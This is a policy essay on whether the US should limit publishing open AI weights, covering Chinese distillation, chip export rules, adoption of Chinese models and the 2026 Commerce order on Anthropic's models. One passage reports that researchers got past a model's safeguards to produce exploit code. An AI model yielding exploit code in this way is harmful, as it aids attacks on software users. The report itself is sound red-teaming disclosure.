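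The companies with more alleged exchanges didn't necessarily produce better models. DeepSeek had by far the fewest in the table but published the second-best open model in November 2026, while MiniMax had over 80 times as many and wasn't among the leaders. This is weak evidence against the official's view, because 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could improve a model more than millions of routine ones, and Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic or never seen what it took from other companies.

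Which models the labs copied is more informative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models at the time. The other cases involved older or weaker models. Yet in the autumn Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three of the British institute's simulated networks. Unless Moonshot was behind that one case, or distilled another strong model, it must have developed a good deal of this skill itself.

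The best evidence that distillation matters is that work at two Chinese labs reportedly slowed when it became harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, cites an insider who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Someone familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too. Both accounts are anonymous, and a lab that is running late has reason to blame outsiders. But if distillation had contributed little, losing access to it shouldn't have disrupted release plans.

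Z.ai's stopgap model, GLM-5.4, suggests that the lab can make up some of the loss. The model, released on 23 November, has 750 billion weights, but Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai will have achieved through engineering much of what it wanted from the larger model.

The evidence fits a view between the official's and the insiders'. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months, but Chinese labs would still make strong models without it. Distillation also tends to keep them behind, since a lab can't copy a skill until a teacher model has it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned in their 2024 paper that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

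### What Chinese labs took from American weights

Anthropic's and OpenAI's allegations concern closed models. A US limit on publishing weights could therefore slow Chinese labs only if those labs also benefit from published American weights.

Llama helped Chinese labs most in 2023 and 2024, but some of that help came from its design rather than its weights. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi models and trained its own weights. Meta had described the architecture in a paper, so withholding the weights would have made little difference. Other projects did need Llama's weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights into a tool for military intelligence. NTIA worried about this kind of use, though the model was small and already out of date.

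By then Chinese researchers also had good Chinese models to build on, such as the Qwen2.5 model that the Shanghai Jiao Tong team used as its student. In November 2026 three Chinese developers had open models that scored higher than any American open model. A Chinese lab may still find useful techniques in American releases, but it has little reason to train on a model weaker than its own.

This could change if an American company published the weights of a frontier model. Published weights would be ideal for training other models to imitate it, because nobody could ban the user, limit the number of questions or hide the reasoning. A lab could also see the exact probability the model gives each possible next word, which carries more information than the word itself, or could train the published weights further instead of imitating the model.

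Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. If Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as planned, no safeguard will be able to stop Moonshot from distilling that model. This is a better argument for a US limit on publishing weights than anything Chinese labs did with Llama, but it applies only to American models that are ahead of the best Chinese ones.

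### Computing power inside China

Chinese labs have less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (6 November 2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimates that Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. A training run that took all of Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger about 14 months, if both used their chips equally well. Epoch found that China has plenty of electricity, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

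The estimate compares only two sites, and Chinese labs don't depend on Horinger alone. Still, it suggests that they would struggle to replace American chips quickly for the largest training runs.

Chinese labs are making more progress in running models on Chinese chips than in training them. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving is easier to spread across weaker chips than training, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests, while training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. V4.1 Flash also takes little computation to run, since it uses only a small share of its weights for each token. DeepSeek's announcement therefore shows that a lab can serve a good model without American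 chips, but it doesn't show that a lab could train one without them.

Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which also runs on Chinese chips, according to Constantin. This should make Z.ai less exposed than Moonshot to American limits, though GLM-5.5 has still fallen behind schedule.

### The limits on computing abroad

US export rules already kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance from May that confirmed this. But a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese lab. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites The Information as saying that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

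A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing chip controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide.

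The rule sets its threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, a measure of computing power that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. KIberblick equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

DeepSeek's figures for V3 show how restrictive that is. The company trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing score as H100s. With 750 of them, training would have taken about five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger and uses 104 billion weights for each token. Training a model of that size on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10^25 operations, 5.7 times as many as V3. At V3's efficiency, that would take about 29 months on 750 chips. A lab under the threshold could still fine-tune models and train small ones, but it couldn't train a new model of that size in time to compete.

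A lab might try to rent smaller amounts from several data centres, but the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those whose networks let them share work as one system. Training needs that kind of link, so splitting the work would help a lab serve customers or generate data more than it would help it train.

The rule has other gaps. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so a Chinese lab could hide behind a front company. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The US has also loosened its policy on direct sales. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. A lab that loses access to rented chips might be able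 to buy some of these chips instead.

The November rule tightened US control of computing power. It also formally removed ECCN 4E091, a control on closed model weights that the AI Diffusion rule had introduced but the government never enforced.

### The reported delays

Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with about three trillion weights. After missing its November date, it hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of 2026. The insider who spoke to Reuters said the new limits on computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The limits can't explain the original delay, because they took effect only in the second half of November.

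Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models and has more to lose. If it loses all foreign access, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more. Kimi K4 would then come out around mid-2027. Moonshot has tried harder to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. Renting in Europe may not help much, since the rule applies to covered chips there too.

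A longer interval between Moonshot's releases would increase its average lag, even if each new model were as close to the American frontier on release day as the last one. Suppose each Kimi model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out. Moonshot would then match a given American model after five months plus, on average, half the interval between its own releases. That comes to eight months if Moonshot releases a model every six months, and 11 if it releases one every 12.

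This raises the average delay that the formula gives for a US publishing limit from 11.2 months to 13.6, assuming a 0.8 chance of Chinese publication and a 24-month horizon. The increase would be smaller if another Chinese lab took Moonshot's place, though none was close behind it in November 2026.

### Slowing Chinese labs or withholding American weights

A limit on American publishing would probably not have delayed K3.1 Pro, because it holds back only what American companies would otherwise have published. Safeguards against distillation or tighter limits on computing might have delayed it, because measures that slow Chinese labs delay everything they release, including models that match closed American ones. Such measures also serve both aims of a publishing limit while leaving American developers free to publish. Criminals wait longer for a model they can download, and the Chinese government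 waits longer for a better model.

These measures have problems. Distillation gives American companies a small version of the holdout problem, because a Chinese lab needs only one strong model to distil from. When OpenAI and Anthropic improved their defences, Moonshot reportedly moved on to Google and Meta. Anthropic has started sharing technical signs of distillation with other labs and cloud companies, which should help if those companies act on them. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which inconveniences honest users too.

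Limits on computing don't require every AI company to cooperate, but they give Chinese labs another reason to switch to Huawei's chips, and the United States would lose influence as the labs switched. The limits could be very effective in 2027 but much less effective a few years later, when Huawei may be making more and better chips.

Neither measure gives a Chinese lab a direct reason to keep its next model closed. The November rule is also too recent to judge, especially as existing data centres have until February to apply for licences. Kimi K4 will be an early test. If Moonshot publishes it in January, on its usual six-month schedule, the insiders will have overstated how much the lab depends on chips abroad.

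## Who uses Chinese weights

Critics say a US limit on publishing weights would leave the open-weight field to China. How much China would gain depends on how many users American open models still have and what those users would switch to. There is plenty of data on the number of users, though all of it is flawed, and much less on what they would switch to.

### Downloads

Hugging Face counts a download each time a person or a program requests a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses these counts to track about 1,500 leading language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, and American models had 723 million.

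More recent figures are larger. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, cites an August Hugging Face report that put Qwen's 2026 downloads at about 2.05 billion, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's figure of over 3 billion also includes earlier years and other websites.

Download counts can overstate or understate use. Automated software tests may download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that copies a model to its servers once counts as one download, however many customers it serves. Small models therefore dominate the counts. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83 per cent of downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1 per cent, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Lambert and Brand found that six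 small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as everything from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

A US limit would presumably cover only large models. DeepSeek leads among models with over 250 billion weights, with 47 per cent of downloads. The second most downloaded model of that size is American, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024.

The most quoted figure comes from Hugging Face's spring review (2026), which reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads in the year to February 2026. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share for the same year as 36.5 per cent, so the lead was under five points. The House committees were still using the 41 per cent figure in November. That figure covers downloads worldwide, so it doesn't measure how much Americans use Chinese models.

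### Derivatives

A derivative is a model made by altering another one. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence that people are building on it. The count of over 100,000 Qwen derivatives dates from March 2026. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August, according to Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506 that month. Hugging Face's count for Qwen was over 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

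Lambert and Brand find that 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on a Chinese model, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. Their count excludes the many derivatives that are just the original model compressed to fit on a laptop, as well as models that almost nobody has downloaded.

腾讯科技 reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. This may overstate American dependence on Chinese models, because the count includes versions that only change the file format or tune the model for a particular chip. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many such conversions and no original model of that size.

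### Token shares

OpenRouter is a marketplace that sends developers' requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens each model handles. Unlike download counts, these token counts measure use. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) repeat figures for American companies that CNBC, Bloomberg and GuruFocus published. Fortune (2026) gives another figure for mid-July.

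| Period | Chinese share (per cent) | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5 | CNBC |
| Average over the prior 12 months | 11 | CNBC |
| Each week from 8 February 2026 | At least 30, with a peak of 46 | CNBC |
| First week of July 2026 | 63 | GuruFocus |
| Mid-July 2026 | 58 | Fortune |
| July 2026 | About 60 | Bloomberg |

*Chinese models' share of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter.*

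Fortune calls 58 per cent a record, but GuruFocus reported a higher figure for two weeks earlier. They evidently count differently, though nobody disputes that the share is rising.

But OpenRouter attracts developers who want to shop around. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google and those that run Qwen on their own servers. According to Fortune (2026), the payments company Ramp found from its customers' spending that only 6.1 per cent of businesses that pay for AI were paying for any platform broadly like OpenRouter in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. On Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

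Chinese models' share of tokens is also much larger than their share of spending. Park says Chinese open models are 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the leading American ones. If they handle 58 per cent of tokens at those prices, and leading American models handle the rest, they account for 12 to 36 per cent of spending. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as Chinese models spread.

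### What the House committees found

The House committees' joint report of 20 November examined three companies. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, in April and added DoorDash to the investigation in July. Airbnb drew their attention because its chief executive had said it was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, who also held classified briefings and private meetings with agencies, researchers and industry.

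Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Cheng (2026) reports in *China's cheap AI flood* that Airbnb had told CNBC that its AI ran mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese models was "limited". Airbnb is large enough that both the usage figures and its statement could be true.

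Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. It said that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

The committees' first finding is that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy but are hard to track. The three companies are good evidence that the models are hard to track, because Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so there were no invoices to find. The companies are weaker evidence of wide use, because the committees picked ones they already had reason to suspect. The report calls them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb,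 DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The other findings cover the reasons for adoption, distillation, Chinese state strategy and security risks.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Besides an American open-weight programme, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product for buyers), and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers. These are limits on use, and they are mild for private business, since Airbnb could apparently keep using Qwen.

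### Price, quality and control

The opposing case is that price and quality are enough to explain why companies choose Chinese models, without a theory of Chinese strategy. Luong's price comparison supports this. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Many companies now send routine work to a cheap model and keep the expensive one for hard problems. The remaining gap in quality doesn't matter to a start-up such as Lindy, described in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

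In their July letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen grant that Chinese weights can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation. But they don't accept that these advantages are enough reason to use the weights, since Huawei's equipment was also cheap and worked.

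Some users care more about control. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and the ability to inspect and change a model among the reasons for adoption. An August letter that Microsoft (2026) published argues that open weights in general give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

The opponents are right that a downloaded model doesn't have to send data to anyone. The committees themselves say that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. They also describe a Chinese military project that would use four Chinese labs' models without an internet connection. Start-ups that can't run a large model themselves often pay an American company to host it, which also keeps the data in the country.

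Self-hosting doesn't remove every risk, though. Bot Mutiny says the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company running those models on its own servers would still have that problem.

Users also come to depend on the next release. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that this dependence would be the source of China's power over adopters, because people who have built their tools and skills around one family of models will want its successor. Moonshot has already used this position a little in Kimi K3's licence, which requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. But Sharma calls the dependence shallow for now. South-East Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese bases, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days.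 DoorDash's answers suggest that American companies' dependence is similarly shallow, except on models deeply embedded in other systems.

### Whether users switched

No US law has yet forced an American developer to stop publishing weights, so there is no direct test of what users would do if one did. The closest evidence is Meta's decline. In January 2025 its Llama models handled 37.4 per cent of the tokens that went to that month's ten most used open models on OpenRouter, the only ones for which Lambert and Brand had data. Llama 4 came out that April and did badly, and by August Llama had dropped out of the top ten. A changing group of Chinese developers took its place, and by January 2026 DeepSeek had 31 per cent and Xiaomi 27 per cent.

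This is roughly what critics of a limit predict, and it took only seven months. The comparison isn't clean, because DeepSeek's V3 and R1 arrived just as Llama was falling behind, and users might have left even if Llama 4 had been decent. We also can't tell from shares whether anyone switched, because new users may have started with DeepSeek.

Downloads suggest that much of the use of Chinese weights was new use. Qwen gained 617 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, but Llama also gained 152 million with hardly any new models. People keep using weights they already have. A limit on publishing would leave existing weights in circulation, so American open models would fall out of use gradually.

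Users have also moved towards American weights when good ones appeared. By May 2026 people had downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times, six times as often as any other model with 100 to 250 billion weights. Early downloads of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were almost as high as those of gpt-oss-120b. This fits the view that most users have little loyalty to Chinese models. A limit strict enough to stop releases like these would have lost American developers a lot of users.

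Scientific papers offer a check on this evidence because they show who the users are. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for models that researchers had used. Among papers that used a single family of models, Llama's share fell from 12.0 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, when Qwen's reached 22.0 per cent. But much of Qwen's rise came from China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin found Chinese open models in 37.1 per cent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions, but only 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. Papers with no visible link to China used other open models twice as often, at 18.5 per cent.

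Those numbers give a rough range for substitution. Suppose researchers with no link to China lost every open model from outside China. If those affected switched to the remaining models in proportion to current use, only about 11 per cent would pick Chinese weights, because most of their colleagues use closed models such as GPT. If they insisted on weights they could download, all of them would have to pick Chinese ones. Someone who only wants a cheap or convenient model is somewhere in between, and a hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company is close to the upper end. The usage data doesn't separate these groups.

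A US limit on publishing weights would have left Chinese models few open-model users to gain on OpenRouter, where they already had 72.7 per cent of the tokens going to leading open models in January 2026. Their share among American companies jumped soon afterwards, though no American developer had withdrawn its weights. Most of that gain probably came from closed American models, which a publishing limit wouldn't affect. American open models would lose more future users than present ones under the limit, since it would prevent another release like gpt-oss.

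## The American restrictions of 2026 and the Chinese releases that followed

The closest thing to a test of the holdout objection came in the summer of 2026, when the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two closed Anthropic models. Within seven weeks, two Chinese labs had published the weights of strong models. But the order restricted access to models on Anthropic's own servers, and Anthropic had no known plan to publish their weights.

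| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
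| 24 July | American companies publish a letter defending open weights |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 20 October | The Department of Homeland Security publishes an order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies |

### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defence against hacking. Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

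The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

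Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the marginal risk from what Amazon had found was close to zero, and the baseline already included a Chinese model. Officials may have worried more about what else the technique could unlock. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern, so the company couldn't tell.

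### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners from every country, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

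It was also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought BIS lacked that power.

Under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users send prompts and get replies without seeing the weights or code. The department could answer that a rival might collect enough replies to copy the model by distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that computers run as a release, even though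 engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Handing over weights would probably count as a release, according to the same essay. The government therefore has a stronger claim to control unpublished weights than a chatbot, but it loses that claim once a developer posts the weights publicly, unless it rewrites the exclusion for published technology. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* notes the irony that open-weight models had avoided export restrictions. The June order restricted models that Anthropic could still monitor and switch off, but no equivalent rule covered open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

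An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress had already asked the department what its criteria were and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

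### How the government relaxed the order

On 26 June Lutnick let a vetted group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. According to DW, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

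The government could still ask for early access to an open-weight model, but adding a filter or limiting access to trusted partners would be useless once the weights were public.

### Z.ai's release the next day

Graylin and Rosenwasser call GLM-5.2 the market's response to the order and say the timing was no coincidence. They see the same motive in two other announcements. Rio de Janeiro's city government announced a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese lab Sakana announced one that it advertised as free from the risk of export controls.

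Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, which was 5:21 a.m. on 13 June in Beijing. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers to its coding service that day and published the weights three days later, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The model has 753 billion weights. DeepSeek's slightly smaller V3 took nearly two months to train, so Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in response to the order.

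Z.ai could have changed its marketing within hours. In the model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, it promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders". This fits Graylin and Rosenwasser's narrower claim that the three developers wanted to present themselves as a way to avoid depending on Washington. Z.ai might also have brought the launch forward, but publishing the weights was its normal practice, as it had done so for earlier GLM models without any such order.

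GLM-5.2 was only a partial replacement for Fable. It ranked second to Fable on a web development leaderboard, so it was the highest-ranked model available there while Fable was offline. On a test of writing business documents, however, Fable scored 1,587 points and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Fable's work would win about 86 per cent of comparisons with GLM-5.2's.

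GLM-5.2 was much cheaper than the closed models that remained available. Most hosting companies charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus. Higher token use offset part of the saving: GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of theft

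Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights 11 days later. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was then the largest open-weight model, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). It scored near the top of industry benchmarks, though the joint American and British test found it well behind in hacking. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes it as dramatically cheaper than comparable American models.

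Few people could run K3 themselves because it was so large. Its file would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision as GLM-5.2's, which takes up 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per weight. But Moonshot published tools for running K3 efficiently, and customers didn't have to rely on American chips. Alibaba said its own chips could run the model, and engineers adapted it for a Huawei system.

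On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on an industrial scale to create K3, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* recounts. He said Moonshot had used Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform designed to evade detection. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions or placement on the Entity List. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models.

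The dates make the accusation hard to accept in full. Before K3's launch, Fable had been on sale for three days in June and 15 in July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers for some late fine-tuning, but most of the work on a model this size must have come earlier. Nathan Lambert, of the Interconnects newsletter, likewise thought that training on Fable's answers had probably had no effect. If Moonshot did distil Fable, the June order kept Moonshot from using it for 19 days, a side benefit that a limit on publishing weights wouldn't have had.

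Moonshot put K3's weights online five days after Bessent's warning. The threat of sanctions evidently didn't dissuade it, although Bessent had threatened to punish distillation and hadn't demanded that Moonshot keep K3 closed. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly points out that the alleged offences, fraudulent access and smuggled chips, had little to do with open weights.

### The argument over a ban

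Some officials had wanted restrictions long before K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List in 2025 and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Security agencies discussed a public warning. Officials who worried about slowing innovation stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had left by July 2026, and K3 revived the idea of a ban.

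David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, those labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. This is one person's account, and OpenAI soon publicly opposed such a ban.

The industry letter of 24 July urged the government to preserve access to models that companies can download and run themselves. Its backers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Just Security puts the number of signatories at 179 and says OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Many of these companies had a commercial reason to sign, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft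 and Amazon rent computers to them. Nearly 200 start-ups also objected to broad restrictions, arguing that losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the big developers of closed models.

Anthropic didn't sign the industry letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban but asked for stronger evaluation of models that could cause serious harm, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He would not restrict lower-risk open models. Just Security raises the concern that such a policy would in practice approve open models from American and European companies and ban Chinese ones based on unproven allegations. This concern is fair for the measures against distillation, which would mainly affect Chinese competitors of Anthropic, but less so for the proposed evaluations, which would apply to any sufficiently capable model, open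 or closed.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, criticized open weights more broadly, calling them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress by discouraging investment in frontier models. If a company spends billions on a model and a rival gives away something similar, the company may struggle to earn the money back. Ball expected a world dominated by open weights to end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, or "full AI communism".

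The International Center for Law & Economics replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models. Investment hadn't collapsed by then either, and Graylin and Rosenwasser expected the largest cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Ball could still be right if many customers leave closed models. But a US limit on publishing weights wouldn't solve the problem he describes while Chinese labs keep giving theirs away. A use limit would protect American developers' sales at home, though they would still face the same competition abroad.

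Just Security, like MacCarthy, proposes making access to the US market depend on a safety assessment for all capable models, Chinese or American, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a problem. Companies that believe a rival has stolen their intellectual property would take the case to the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports.

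This matches the rule to the danger. It also imposes few requirements on Chinese developers that China doesn't already impose on American ones, since China screens public AI services before launch. But withdrawing a model from the market works much better for a hosted service than for weights that companies have already downloaded, so the first test matters most. If Moonshot refused to submit a model and published it anyway, the rule could only limit the model's use, with the same weaknesses as any other use limit.

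### What the government did

Before K3 appeared, the administration had already held off on one set of restrictions on Chinese companies. According to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), which cites Reuters, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration did not proceed because it feared worsening relations with Beijing. An expert quoted in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the reported decision a positive signal.

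Listing DeepSeek would have made it harder for the company to buy American technology. It wouldn't by itself have stopped Americans from downloading DeepSeek's weights, because the list restricts what Americans supply to a company. Just Security calls it "puzzling" to use export controls against imports. A listing might still deter American companies from using DeepSeek's models, even if doing so remained legal.

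The government did restrict its own use of DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security's order is dated 24 July but became public only in October, 87 days later, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). The order, issued under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

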